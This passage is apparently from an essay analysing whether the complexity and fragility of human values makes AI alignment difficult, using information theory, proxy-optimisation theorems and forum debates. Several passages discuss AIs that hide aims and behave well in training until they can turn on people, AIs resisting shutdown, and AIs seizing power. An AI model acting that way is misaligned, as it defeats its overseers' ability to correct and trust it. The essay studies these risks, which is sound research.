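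V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is what o is worth for its own sake and Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes to the expected value of some further outcome x. Suppose Miriam counts having the flu as −100 and not having it as 0, and believes that a vaccination would lower her risk from 15% to 5%. Her expected loss falls from 15 to 5, so she values the vaccination at 10, even though she gets nothing from it directly. Anyone who knows how she feels about the flu and what she believes about vaccines can work this out without asking her.

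This shortens the description considerably, because most things people want would need no entry of their own given a model of how the world works. The function r still needs entries for whatever people value for its own sake, and Frankena's list was meant to contain exactly those things. De Font-Reaulx mentions the proposal that r measures only pleasure and pain, but calls it empirically implausible. The reduction is also in relative complexity, since it depends on already having the world model.

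Heylighen is much less hopeful about a compact formula. A shopper choosing a product may care about its price, safety, beauty, reliability and sustainability, and will think of more criteria with time. Even with only 24 criteria, someone would have to decide how to score and weigh each one, and their contributions might not simply add up. The length of the description depends largely on whether they do. If they do, 24 weights are enough. If each pair of criteria interacts, there are 276 more numbers to set, and if every combination matters in its own way, there are about 16.8 million. Heylighen concludes that a complete utility function is impossible, partly because no physical computer could evaluate all the possible outcomes. That reason concerns the computation needed to apply a function, which can be enormous even when the function is short. His observation that people are unaware of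 most of the values they rely on supports A1 more directly.

Another argument for a limit on how complex human values can be is that people can't care about what they can't comprehend. To form a preference about something, the argument goes, a person has to be able to consider it, and human values took shape in minds with limited powers. The usual objection is that people judge many things by means they don't understand. For example, someone may find a song beautiful and make up the reasons afterwards. A defender of the limit replied that the brain machinery behind such judgements is part of what people can comprehend. On that definition the limit exists, but it is as high as the complexity of a human brain, which is consistent with almost any estimate anyone has proposed.

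### Which values count as ours

"Our values" may mean the judgements that one person would make today. De Font-Reaulx uses "values" this way, so a person's values include how they would judge things they have never thought about. A2 is hard to deny on this meaning, because a program that reproduced all of someone's present judgements would need their tastes, their loyalties and much of what they remember. It would also reproduce their mistakes. De Font-Reaulx's example is a person who values smoking only because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health.

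Many people would rather that an AI acted on considered judgements, the ones a person would hold after learning more and resolving the conflicts among their intuitions. Philosophers call this settled state reflective equilibrium. If s is a person's present outlook and R is the procedure of reflection, including any new information it takes in, then

K(R(s)) ≤ K(s) + K(R) + c

where c is a small constant. Reflection can therefore throw away any amount of complexity, but it can add only as much as the procedure and the new information contain. Whether it would throw most of it away is what Dai and his critics disagree about. *Complexity of value* admits that nobody can establish the thesis for certain without first settling on a theory of what makes something right, and it names reflective equilibrium as a candidate. The answer might also vary from person to person. Someone with a strong intuition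 that morality is simple could end up with simple values while their neighbour, reflecting just as carefully, does not.

"Our" may also refer to humanity. Heylighen notes that people disagree about whether junk food, drugs or abortion count as harm. A complete record of humanity's values would have to include such differences, and if it took 1,000 bits to describe what is peculiar to each of eight billion people, the differences alone would fill a terabyte. The values that almost everyone shares could be much simpler than any one person's, because they leave out these differences. An AI that only had to avoid killing people or tampering with their minds wouldn't need to know what makes a good film.

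Dai considers an even more modest case, an AI that makes a cheeseburger and otherwise leaves the world alone. He suggests that its utility function could penalise anything of consequence that crosses a boundary on the map, except the cheeseburger. This function is short only if "of consequence" can be defined briefly, and Dai doesn't define it.

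## How close to human values an AI's values must be

Even if human values take a million bits to write down, alignment could still be easy, because an AI might not need exactly those values. Both arguments rely on the unstated premise that only a narrow range of values would be good enough. The argument from absolute complexity needs this premise because a process that is very unlikely to produce one particular value function may still be likely to produce one of many acceptable ones. The argument from pointing needs it because a rough description is easier to give than an exact one. When pressed about complexity in a forum exchange, one defender of the pessimistic view replied that they had deliberately appealed to the fragility of value instead. In their view, an AI with almost the right concept of value would not produce an almost good result.

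### Counting the acceptable settings

Coin tosses produce one exact K-bit value function with a chance of 2^-K. If s of the bits may take any setting, there are 2^s acceptable descriptions, so the chance of getting one of them is

2^s × 2^-K = 2^-(K−s)

If s of the K bits that specify human values are free to vary, a random draw has to match only the other K−s. When 900,000 of a million bits are free, the chance of matching the other 100,000 is about 10^-30,103. When 999,990 are free, the chance is 1 in 1,024. Tolerance therefore gives a random draw a realistic chance only if it covers nearly all the bits.

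Tolerance might instead mean that a limited number of errors is acceptable wherever they occur. Suppose up to 10,000 of the million bits can be wrong. About 2^81,000 descriptions are then acceptable, and the chance of picking one at random rises from 2^-1,000,000 to about 2^-919,000. Coin tosses would still almost certainly fail, because they get about half the bits wrong. But a training process that gets each bit right 99.5% of the time makes about 5,000 errors, so its result is almost always acceptable.

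Picking values by coin toss also makes all acceptable value functions equally likely. Under a simplicity prior, the chance of getting an acceptable function is at least the weight of the simplest one. An AI that only wanted to switch itself off would probably be harmless, and its goal would be simple no matter how complex human values are. It would also be useless, so developers need values that make an AI both safe and useful.

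### A future without boredom

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that the acceptable range of AI values is narrow. He claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals shaping it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. His best-known example is a mind with almost all of our values except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time.

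Yudkowsky gives two more examples. One mind wants the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but doesn't care whether it has really done so. Another makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them. He isn't sure the second mind is possible. He claims that there is more than one value whose omission would ruin the future, but not that this is true of every value.

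Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent agent need not get bored, even though boredom is useful. In his view, most possible agents would explore only as much as was efficient and then repeat the best option they had found. People want novelty for its own sake because evolution turned a useful means into an end.

In the essay, Yudkowsky says he would be happy with a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures and aims he couldn't understand. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and suggests that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved only these three. If so, much of a full description of human values could change without disaster. The parts that couldn't change might still be complex, because "sympathy", like "friendship" on Frankena's list, is a short description only to someone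 who already understands the word.

### Missing noses and near misses

Each of Yudkowsky's examples removes something completely. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that such examples are weak evidence about smaller errors. A face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face, but programs that learn from photographs almost never generate faces without noses. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face might forget the nose, but Grace expects a system trained on many examples to make smaller mistakes. She can't describe a slight error in a utility function that would be catastrophic, and asks whether it would be a disaster if an AI valued satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy.

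Grace also argues that "human values" covers a range rather than a single point. People would probably still disagree after any amount of reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fell within that range, a future it controlled should be no worse, on average, than one controlled by other people. Incentives make a wider range of values tolerable, because even people with bad intentions mostly behave acceptably when it is in their interest. She expects incentives to work less well on more capable AIs.

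The question is then whether an AI's values are close enough to ours. Grace mentions two things that could increase the distance. A finite set of examples leaves room for error, and training might accidentally produce a system that pretends to have the intended values while it waits for a chance to pursue its own, which could be almost anything. She thinks the distance could be very small if developers avoid creating such a system.

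Grace's comparison with faces has a weakness. A face generator produces typical faces, while an AI that pursues a goal looks for the outcome that scores highest. One forum commenter argued that the relevant image is the one a trained network would rate as the most face-like of all possible images. That image need not look like a face. The comparison is therefore reassuring about systems that produce ordinary good outcomes, but much less so about systems that search for extreme ones.

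### Stating the claim exactly

Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, describes value fragility in terms of two agents, A and B, whose values differ slightly after reflection. Value is fragile if a future optimised very intensely for A's values will, by default, be quite low in value for B.

He distinguishes fragility from the claim that agents who start out slightly different will have different values after reflecting. His best guess is that this claim is false, because slightly different versions of one person would often converge on the same values. Fragility could then be true without the initial differences between such people causing harm.

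Carlsmith also gives counterexamples to fragility. If agent A wants as many paperclips as possible and agent B wants at least one, A's ideal future suits B perfectly. People who care mainly about preventing suffering lose little if the universe fills up with paperclips or rocks. Even a little concern from A about how things go for B may be enough to prevent disaster, especially when modest resources would satisfy most of B's wants.

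He thinks it is important to the argument that the AI optimises to some extreme degree. Paperclips are a misleading example of slightly wrong values, because a desire for paperclips is very different from human values. An AI might instead have slightly wrong concepts of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. It is far less clear how hard such an AI would have to optimise before its behaviour diverged radically from that of an AI with the right concepts.

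The argument for fragility may also prove too much, since it would apply to differences between humans. In a January 2024 essay, Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's claim that if someone began to mutate an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI created from it would fall off rapidly. By that standard, two utilitarians with slightly different definitions of perfect pleasure would each find the other's ideal universe almost worthless. Some of Carlsmith's friends approve of endlessly repeated bliss, or of ideal experiences with no contact with reality, and Yudkowsky counts both as ruined futures.

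Carlsmith nevertheless suspects that many people's ideal futures would be pretty great by his standards. If he is right, either human values become very similar on reflection or value is less fragile than the argument implies. Someone who thinks other people's values are close enough to their own, but that an AI's could not be, has to explain the difference.

### Goodhart's law and the omitted attribute

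According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. If a school pays teachers for test results, they may drill pupils for the test until the scores no longer reflect what the pupils know.

Carlsmith considers an extreme version of this law the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility. Two value functions can agree closely about ordinary outcomes, but their agreement may break down in the far larger space that a powerful optimiser searches. If it breaks down completely, the outcome that one function rates highest is no better than a random one according to the other, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing to us. Carlsmith says the argument is not airtight, because it doesn't yet explain when and why the agreement fails.

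*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about one way an AI's values can fail to match a person's. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and their utility U increases with each one. Each attribute also uses resources, which are limited, so at the limit the world can have more of one attribute only by having less of another. A robot is given a proxy utility function that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and it maximizes that proxy.

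If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score.

This might not be very bad if the lowest possible value is tolerable. The main theorem therefore adds the condition that, for every utility level u, the possible states with utility at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, for any utility level u, any such proxy and any omitted attribute, fully optimising the proxy brings utility down to u or below if the attribute's minimum is low enough. The condition is also necessary, since without it a robot can fully optimise some proxies without causing this loss.

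Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If none of them can fall below zero, different objectives lead to these results:

| What the system maximises | Final values of the four attributes | True utility |
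|---|---|---|
| All four, correctly weighted | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |
| All four, with two weights 10% too high and two 10% too low | 5.5, 5.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 19.9 |
| Revenue and engagement only | 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 |

Leaving out two attributes loses 29% of the achievable utility, while getting every weight wrong by 10% loses only 0.5%. Even the larger loss is limited, because the floor is zero. The theorem's disastrous result requires a proxy that gives some attribute no weight, attributes that compete for resources, a low enough floor, and a robot that optimises without limit. A proxy that omits boredom meets the first assumption, but the theorem doesn't cover the small errors Grace expects from a trained system.

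Small errors can still be serious when combined with other mistakes. Suppose that four goods share a budget of 100 and that true utility is the sum of the square roots of the amounts spent on them. Spending 25 on each gives the highest utility, 20. A proxy that adds up the amounts, with a tiny bonus for one good, leads a system to spend all 100 on that good, which gives a true utility of only 10. The tiny bonus does this much damage because the proxy ignores diminishing returns, roughly as a mind without boredom would.

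### When optimising a proxy stays harmless

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that two changes to the model can prevent the loss. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its current level, improvements in a suitably chosen proxy are real improvements. Alternatively, the person can give the robot a list of the attributes that matter most at the moment and update it as the world changes. This works if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up, and does not stop the person from changing the proxy.

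*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an error of the kind Grace could not think of. An agent receives a large reward M for reaching its goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Another state is valuable only as a means to the goal. Suppose a proxy reward function is correct except that it gives M/20 for each step the agent spends in this other state. If the agent would otherwise reach the goal once every 1,000 steps, it would earn about M/1,000 per step by pursuing the goal but M/20 per step by staying in that state, so it stays there and never reaches the goal. A faulty reward only a twentieth the size of the largest one can therefore completely change what an agent does. The example doesn't show how often training produces such errors, but the human taste for novelty, as Yudkowsky explains it, is also a means that became an end.

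In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue more broadly that almost any fixed objective that rates outcomes will lead a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. They compare an agent that knows nothing, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, with a capable agent that has an arbitrary goal, such as a superintelligent robot that might rearrange the whole world. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V, somewhere between what these two agents would achieve.

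They then ask how much information about the designer's true preferences r* a proxy r̂ must contain to stay above the threshold. Their lower bound is

I(r*; r̂) ≥ D / p

Here p describes the single outcome that is easiest to attain on average. It is the chance that a capable agent could bring about that outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face. Dividing by p accounts for the need for alternatives, since the designer doesn't know in advance which safe outcomes will be attainable. When ε is small, D is approximately V × log2(1/ε). In a simple case, ε is about the share of outcomes that are safe.

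For an AI that maintains software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives. But D depends on how many bits it takes to find a safe outcome, which can be far fewer than it takes to write one out. If one outcome in a thousand is safe and V is 0.5, D is at most five bits. With a billion alternatives, the bound is then at most about 600 megabytes, which is not prohibitive. Safe outcomes might be far rarer than one in a thousand, since most conceivable sequences of events are nonsense, but the theorem takes their rarity as an input and does not establish it.

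The result also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the result to groups of outcomes that share a reward, though the groups are still independent. Human judgements are much more regular. Someone who condemns poisoning a neighbour will almost certainly condemn drowning one, and a learner can use that regularity.

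The same paper proves a more encouraging result, called Goldilocks' Law. Even if a proxy can contain only a tiny amount of information about the designer's preferences, some proxy, optimised to a limited degree, will do better than acting in ignorance. The only condition is that the policies that look best in ignorance sometimes differ in how good they really are. Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a model close to its pretrained version or by ending training early, but the theorem doesn't establish how much optimisation is safe.

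### Easier targets

An AI might not need human values at all to be safe. Yudkowsky distinguishes a sovereign AI from a corrigible one. A sovereign AI wants exactly what we would want on reflection, so people could let it shape the future even if they couldn't stop it. A corrigible AI doesn't want exactly what we want but doesn't kill us or take over. People often use "corrigible" more specifically for an AI that accepts correction.

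In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that a sovereign AI would need exactly the right values. He thinks developers should instead build AIs that follow instructions safely, an approach that should tolerate more error. The AI would have to reject dangerous actions, such as resisting shutdown, whenever it had the opportunity to take them, but its reasons could be quite unlike a human's. Carlsmith compares such an AI to an image classifier that is reliable enough for ordinary use even though specially altered pictures can fool it.

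He admits that this doesn't remove every danger. An AI with some long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its other motives don't forbid, and strange motives make its behaviour in new situations harder to predict. He says that Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigibility is a better near-term aim than sovereignty but expect attempts to achieve it to fail.

A corrigible AI needs to recognise whose instructions to follow and what would count as resisting correction. People can tell it many of their other values as they go, much as the person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model updates the AI's proxy objective. Human values are still complex, but an AI that asks before doing anything drastic doesn't need to know all the details in advance.

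An even weaker requirement is that the AI not kill everyone. Yudkowsky is pessimistic about getting a powerful AI to meet even this one. He has written that when he calls alignment lethally difficult, he does not mean matching human values exactly or resolving moral dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree.

The complexity of human values can't be the main reason for this pessimism. Defining "leave people alive" in terms of atoms would take many bits, but so would defining "leave cats alive", and that has nothing to do with how complex human values are. Pessimism about such a modest target has to rest on other claims, such as that nobody knows how to make an AI want any specific thing, or that many different goals would give an AI reason to take control of resources people need. Carlsmith similarly argues that if an AI could seize power easily, even perfect long-term values might give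 it a reason to do so, and the fragility of value would mainly affect how good the future was afterwards.

Complexity matters again if an AI optimises hard for the weaker target. An AI whose only goal was to keep as many people alive as possible might keep them unconscious in tanks. "Don't kill anyone" works better as a limit on an AI that does ordinary tasks and accepts correction than as a powerful optimiser's only goal.

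How much error is tolerable also depends on how long people can correct it. *But exactly how complex and fragile* argues that fragility is most worrying if an AI takes over suddenly and keeps its values forever. If AI gains influence gradually, people can keep modifying it, and the outcome depends on whether they correct its values faster than it gains power. Another forum participant, explaining MIRI's view, replied that an early AI must also be safe enough for its successors to be safe. Each generation may help design the next, and that process can put heavy optimisation pressure on errors that were harmless in the first system.

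## The argument from absolute complexity

The commenter who separated the two arguments in 2024 numbered the steps of each. The argument from absolute complexity takes A2, the claim that human values are algorithmically complex, and adds these steps, given here in paraphrase:

B1. Some process gives an AI its values, and that process makes some values more probable than others.

B2. People want to shift those probabilities so that the AI ends up with human values.

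B3. Nobody understands how to shift them toward anything specific.

B4. If nobody shifts them, they probably include a large penalty for absolute complexity, so the AI is less likely to get a more complex utility function.

C1. Since human values are complex, an AI is therefore unlikely to have them unless someone intervenes skilfully.

C2. Since nobody has that skill, an AI is unlikely to have human values.

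The probabilities in B1 make up the values-distribution, whose existence is hard to deny. A training run starts from random numbers and processes its data in shuffled order, so two runs of the same procedure can end differently. Even a procedure that always gave the same values would have a distribution, with all the probability on one outcome. B2 states an aim, and neither conclusion depends on it.

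### From the premises to the conclusions

C1 follows from A2 and B4 only if the penalty is severe, because something can be less likely than its rivals without being unlikely. A simplicity prior's penalty is severe enough, since it gives a million-bit function a weight of about 2^-1,000,000. Any process must impose a penalty of this size on average. There are roughly 2^K functions with a complexity of K bits, and their probabilities can't add up to more than one, so a typical function of that complexity can't have a probability much above 2^-K.

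But human values need not be typical. Children regularly grow up with roughly human values, however complex those are, because genes and upbringing carry the necessary information. A standard result in algorithmic information theory puts a limit on such exceptions. If P is the values-distribution and v is a particular set of values, then

K(v) ≤ log2(1/P(v)) + K(P) + c

where K(P) is the length of the shortest program that computes the distribution and c is a small constant. Rearranging gives

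P(v) ≤ 2^-(K(v) − K(P) − c)

A process that can be fully described in a thousand bits has almost no chance of producing values that take a million bits to describe. But if the description of the process has to include an enormous body of human writing, K(P) may be far larger than K(v), and the theorem sets no useful limit. B4 is therefore an empirical claim about how training works, and the complexity of human values doesn't establish it.

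The step from C1 to C2 also has a gap. B3 is the claim that people don't understand how to steer the values-distribution, but C2 requires that they won't succeed in steering it. People can sometimes succeed without understanding the mechanism, as farmers did when they bred cattle for milk for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. B4 describes what happens if nobody steers, but developers of an actual AI will push its values in some direction, however clumsily. C2 therefore needs the further premise that clumsy steering is hardly better than none.

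### What the argument leaves unsaid

The argument also assumes that an AI has definite values, which Soares doubts will be true of the first powerful systems. In a clarification for MIRI (2023), he predicted that the first minds people build will by default be a tangle of makeshift parts, with no separate component that holds a goal. Their eventual behaviour would depend on how they resolved their internal conflicts over time. He expects a full superintelligence to have settled on a particular goal, at least in how it behaves, but by then it would not let anyone change it.

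B1 is compatible with this picture if the values-distribution covers the values an AI eventually settles on. Steering then becomes harder, because developers' influence on the early system must survive the later reorganisation. But if a system never settles on one goal, no single utility function describes it. C2 would be trivially true of such a system and would be little help in judging whether it was dangerous.

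A second assumption is that only a narrow range of values would be acceptable. If Carlsmith is right that developers should aim for an AI that follows instructions safely, C2 could be true without being alarming, because an AI could lack human values and still be safe to use.

C2 also describes present ignorance. It becomes a forecast only if we assume that nobody will learn to steer an AI's values before it matters. In *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky says he doesn't consider any of the difficulties impossible for human science to solve in a hundred years. He worries that people will have to get the first critical attempt right using immature methods. He gives an example from the history of neural networks, which need a function to determine how strongly each unit responds to its input. For decades, most researchers used the sigmoid, a complicated function that transmits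 training signals badly through many layers. The field took that long to find and adopt ReLU, a much better and very simple function that returns the input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

The example supports the claim that a simple solution can go unnoticed for a long time, but it doesn't show how long this solution will take to find, or how much time there is.

### Alice and her cells

Barnett had objected that a function that reliably rates outcomes would serve as a pointer, a short way of referring to human values however complex they are. But none of B1 to B4 is about how hard it is to refer to human values, so someone can accept all four and also accept that a short pointer exists. The commenter used a story about growing meat to explain why the pointer doesn't help.

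Alice wants a cow stem cell that she can grow in large vats to make something like meat. In her world, sequencing a genome costs a billion dollars, so she can't look at her cells' genes and keep the best ones. She can only test the final product, by growing a large batch from a line of cells, checking whether the tissue is good to eat, and waiting to see whether the line lasts a year without mutating beyond repair. These tests are expensive and don't work, because when she selects cells that make slightly more meat-like tissue, she also selects strongly for very bad traits such as cancer-like growths. She estimates that a suitable cell needs about 500 alleles, or gene variants, chosen for the purpose. That won't happen by accident, so her method has to put them there.

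Bob tells her that a new paper contains a polygenic score for this trait, a program that takes a genome and rates how well the cells would do. He says they now have a short description of the target, because they can refer to the program.

Alice isn't convinced that the score is correct. Even if it is, she says, it solves a different part of the problem, because she would know what to put in the genome but still have no way of putting it there.

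Bob reminds Alice that she had blamed the target's complexity, and says the target is no longer complex. Alice agrees that its relative complexity has fallen. A random program on her computer is now far more likely to print the right genome, because it can use the file with the score. But random programs on her computer don't make her cells. She measures complexity against the process that does, which mostly operates independently.

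To put numbers on her answer, suppose each of the 500 variants has an even chance of appearing in a given cell, independently of the others. The chance that one cell has them all is 2^-500, or about 3 × 10^-151, both before and after the paper is published.

Barnett's function corresponds to the score, and training an AI on its behaviour corresponds to growing batches and tasting the result. The analogy succeeds as a defence of the argument's logic because it shows that being able to describe a target is not the same as being able to produce it.

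However, much of the story depends on the price of sequencing. If reading a genome cost $100, Alice could score 1,000 cells, keep the best, let it multiply and mutate, and repeat. Each round could supply up to about ten bits of selection, because picking one cell in 1,000 narrows the field by a factor of roughly 2^10. A reliable score and a cheap way to apply it would therefore let her steer the cells' evolution.

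Developers can easily apply a rating function to an AI's outputs millions of times. But an AI's outputs are more like Alice's tissue than her cells' genomes. Rating outputs steers the AI toward the right values only if those are the values that produce good outputs in training. Alice's cancerous cells show how selection on results can go wrong.

Another participant objected that the analogy works only if developers have no idea how to use what an AI knows to direct what it does. They argued that this was true when Yudkowsky wrote his early essays, but that by 2024 there were several plausible plans for directing an AI toward its own understanding of human values. The reply was that this was incorrect, and also off topic, because the discussion was about how complexity relates to the difficulty of alignment. The objection may be off topic as far as the logic goes, but the plans would matter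 a great deal to whether the conclusion is true, since a plan that worked would make B3 false.

### Whether a simple target would do any better

One participant thought the argument's conclusion would follow without the premise that human values are complex. If an AI's values come from a simplicity prior that nobody can steer, the AI would be very unlikely to share our values even if they were much simpler than they are. There are 2^N strings of N bits, so we would have little chance of getting the right one by luck unless N is very small. N isn't very small even for the crude proposals that Yudkowsky criticised in his early writing, since a proposal that mentions "humans" has to specify what counts as a human.

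Hitting a 100-bit target would take about 40 trillion years on average, even with a billion independent draws from a simplicity prior every second. A million-bit target is far less likely to be hit, but the difference doesn't matter in practice, because nobody would expect to hit either one.

Yudkowsky's own remarks support this objection. In a February 2024 comment, he guessed that a few tens of thousands of bits might have to go into an AI's preferences, and used 13,333 as a stand-in for the unknown number. He added that anything between a hundred bits and a billion is "approximately the same problem from our standpoint". If he is right, most of the dispute over how complex human values are does not affect the argument.

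He also said that the story of the outcome pump isn't meant to show that putting the bits into the preferences is difficult. The story is consistent with it being as easy as having people enter 13,333 yes-or-no answers by hand. At ten seconds an answer, one person could do that in about 37 hours. The amount of information would then not be an obstacle, provided there was somewhere to enter it.

*Diamond maximizer*, another Arbital entry, makes a related point with a deliberately simple goal. It asks for a description of a program that would create about as much diamond as any agent physically could. The program may use unlimited computing power, as long as it would work on some sufficiently powerful physical computer. The entry calls this problem extremely hard and concludes that the difficulty of alignment is "not just due to" the complexity of value. Soares adds, in the clarification for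 MIRI, that people sometimes respond with training methods that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts. This misses the purpose of the exercise, which is to get a mind that cleanly pursues one chosen objective.

Complexity still plays a small part in the original argument. If human values took only five bits to specify, a simplicity prior would give them a chance of about 3%, and a developer who could train and safely inspect a hundred AIs would probably find a good one. A2 rules this out, but so would the weaker claim that human values take more than a few dozen bits, which nearly everyone in the debate would grant. Wei Dai's doubts about whether human values are more complex than a pleasure-maximiser's don't undermine this version of the argument, since a pleasure-maximiser's goal would also be too complex to get by luck.

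The complexity of human values might also not matter if the AI has to learn something even more complex. One commenter considers a simple model in which some possible AIs have hidden aims, behave well in training because it serves those aims, and turn on people when they get a good opportunity. Suppose training finds such AIs only when it searches among systems above a certain level of complexity. Developers are then safe as long as none of the behaviour they want requires a system above that level. Whether they cross it depends on the most complex thing they ask for, and the commenter doubts that ordinary moral restraint is more complex than, say, inventing molecular nanotechnology. Once they cross it, the complexity of the goal they intended makes no difference.

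### When developers have some control

The participant who thought complexity played no role in the argument also suggested a way to give it one. Developers might have some control over an AI's values, but not enough to determine them completely. A random process biased toward simplicity would determine the rest. The developers' control might then be enough to make a simple target likely, but too little to achieve a complex one.

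Suppose the developers' efforts rule out everything except a share 2^-b of the values-distribution, measured by probability. That is b bits of steering. If the target has an original weight of 2^-K and is still among the remaining possibilities, its new chance is

2^-K / 2^-b = 2^-(K−b)

as long as b is no larger than K. Each bit of steering doubles the chance of success, and each extra bit of complexity halves it. With 95 bits of steering, the results are as follows:

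| Complexity of the target | Chance with no steering | Chance with 95 bits of steering |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 8 × 10^-31 | 3% |
| 120 bits | 8 × 10^-37 | 1 in 34 million |
| 13,333 bits | 10^-4,014 | 10^-3,985 |
| 1,000,000 bits | 10^-301,030 | 10^-301,001 |

In the first row, steering turns a hopeless project into one that might succeed after a few dozen attempts, if failed attempts do no harm. In the last row, the same amount of steering makes no practical difference. Whether the project is feasible now depends on complexity, which was not the case in the original argument.

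For a given amount of steering, the chance of hitting a target falls from almost certain to less than one in a thousand as the target's complexity rises by only ten bits. Complexity therefore matters when it determines whether human values fall above or below the limit. If developers could supply only 95 bits, values of 13,333 bits and values of a million bits would again pose the same problem, because both would be far above the limit.

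The calculation assumes that all the steering is in the right direction. If developers confidently rule out a region that contains human values, they reduce the chance to zero no matter how many bits they have applied. It also assumes that the complexity in the table matches the actual values-distribution, so that K means log2(1/P(v)). A function's complexity can differ by hundreds of bits between two reasonable programming languages, far more than the five bits that separate 95 from 100.

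A reply in the thread gave an example of very weak steering. How researchers make AI more capable might affect how likely it is to be highly ambitious, meaning that it tries to shape the whole future rather than being easily satisfied. An AI with human values would probably be ambitious too, so making ambition more likely might raise the chance of getting human values by half a bit, which multiplies it by about 1.4. This is negligible for a target of thousands of bits. Developers could therefore have real influence over one feature of an AI's values and still be nowhere near determining the rest.

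### Steering that grows with the target

A training method that can set one feature of an AI's values can perhaps set many, so a fixed number of bits may be the wrong model of how much training can shape those values. Suppose human values have n independent features and training gets each one right 99% of the time. The chance that every feature is right is 0.99^n, which is 37% for 100 features, about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000, and about 2 × 10^-44 for 10,000. In this model, complexity still makes success less likely, even though training sets more features correctly as their number grows.

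This result depends heavily on requiring perfection. With 1,000 features, training would get about ten wrong on average. If up to 20 errors, in any features, were acceptable, it would succeed more than 99% of the time. The argument from complexity therefore depends mostly on the fragility of value.

The argument also depends on the features being independent. In another discussion, a defender of MIRI's view argued that complexity multiplies the difficulty of giving an AI the right preferences, but isn't the issue by itself. They said that an AI with half of the skills for solving hard problems will benefit from acquiring the rest, whereas an AI with half of human values is under no extra pressure to acquire the other half. Developers would therefore have to supply each part separately.

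Their opponent disagreed, because feedback in training gets more detailed as a system's mistakes get smaller. An AI that has learned not to lie, but hasn't learned that it may lie to Nazis, will receive a penalty for that mistake and learn the exception. Learning the broad rule would make the detail easier to teach. This is plausible for any mistake that shows up in training, but it doesn't apply to errors that don't affect the AI's behaviour until later, which are the ones the defender of MIRI's view had in mind.

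Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has proved a result that resembles the partial-control argument. In his model, N agents, including humans, must reach approximate agreement on M objectives with high probability. He shows that once M or N is large enough, no amount of computing power or rationality can remove the overhead of getting them to agree. He concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable and that people will have to choose fewer values or prioritize among them. The theorem supports the general idea that alignment gets harder when there is more to align. But it measures the information agents must exchange to reach agreement, not the information developers must get into an AI's goals. An AI could agree with people's ratings of every outcome and still not act on them.

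### Whether the repaired argument is the same one

The repaired version keeps the values-distribution and its penalty for complexity but replaces B3, the premise that nobody knows how to steer toward anything specific. The new premise is that developers can steer, but their steering falls short of what human values require by more than a few bits. This is a different argument, and it is harder to make because it requires comparing the amount of steering developers can supply with the complexity of the values they need, after subtracting whatever is free to vary. The thread contains no estimate of how much steering developers can supply.

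The participant who proposed the repair wondered whether it was just the argument from pointing, or a version of it. Both imply that more complex values take more work. Whether the two arguments are the same depends on what developers can steer. If developers have to build up an AI's values piece by piece, as Alice would have to build up her genome, then the absolute complexity of human values determines how much steering they need, and a short pointer to those values does not reduce that amount.

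But suppose they can get an AI to adopt a concept already in its world model as its goal. If the model contained a billion concepts and each were equally likely to be chosen, specifying one would take about 30 bits, so 95 bits of steering would be more than enough even if the concept took a million bits to write out. The relevant quantity would then be relative complexity, and the repaired argument would become the argument from pointing. Barnett's objection would fully apply to this argument, though it had no force against the original version.

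## Whether training favours simple values

B4 is the claim that, unless someone steers, an AI's values come from a distribution that heavily penalises absolute complexity. This concerns what training does, so experiments on neural networks can test part of it. Goals are hard to identify inside a network, so the experiments count functions instead. A function here means the answers a network would give to every possible input.

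### Random networks and simple functions

The function a neural network computes depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied what networks compute before training, when their parameters are random. Their main test network took seven binary digits as input and gave one as output. Seven digits allow 128 inputs, so a string of 128 binary digits, one output for each input, specifies the network's function. There are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, such functions. In their largest run, they drew ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function came up.

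Some functions came up many times in ten billion draws, though even one repeat would have been extremely unlikely if all functions were equally likely. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. The most common function has a probability of about 1% under that law, and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely.

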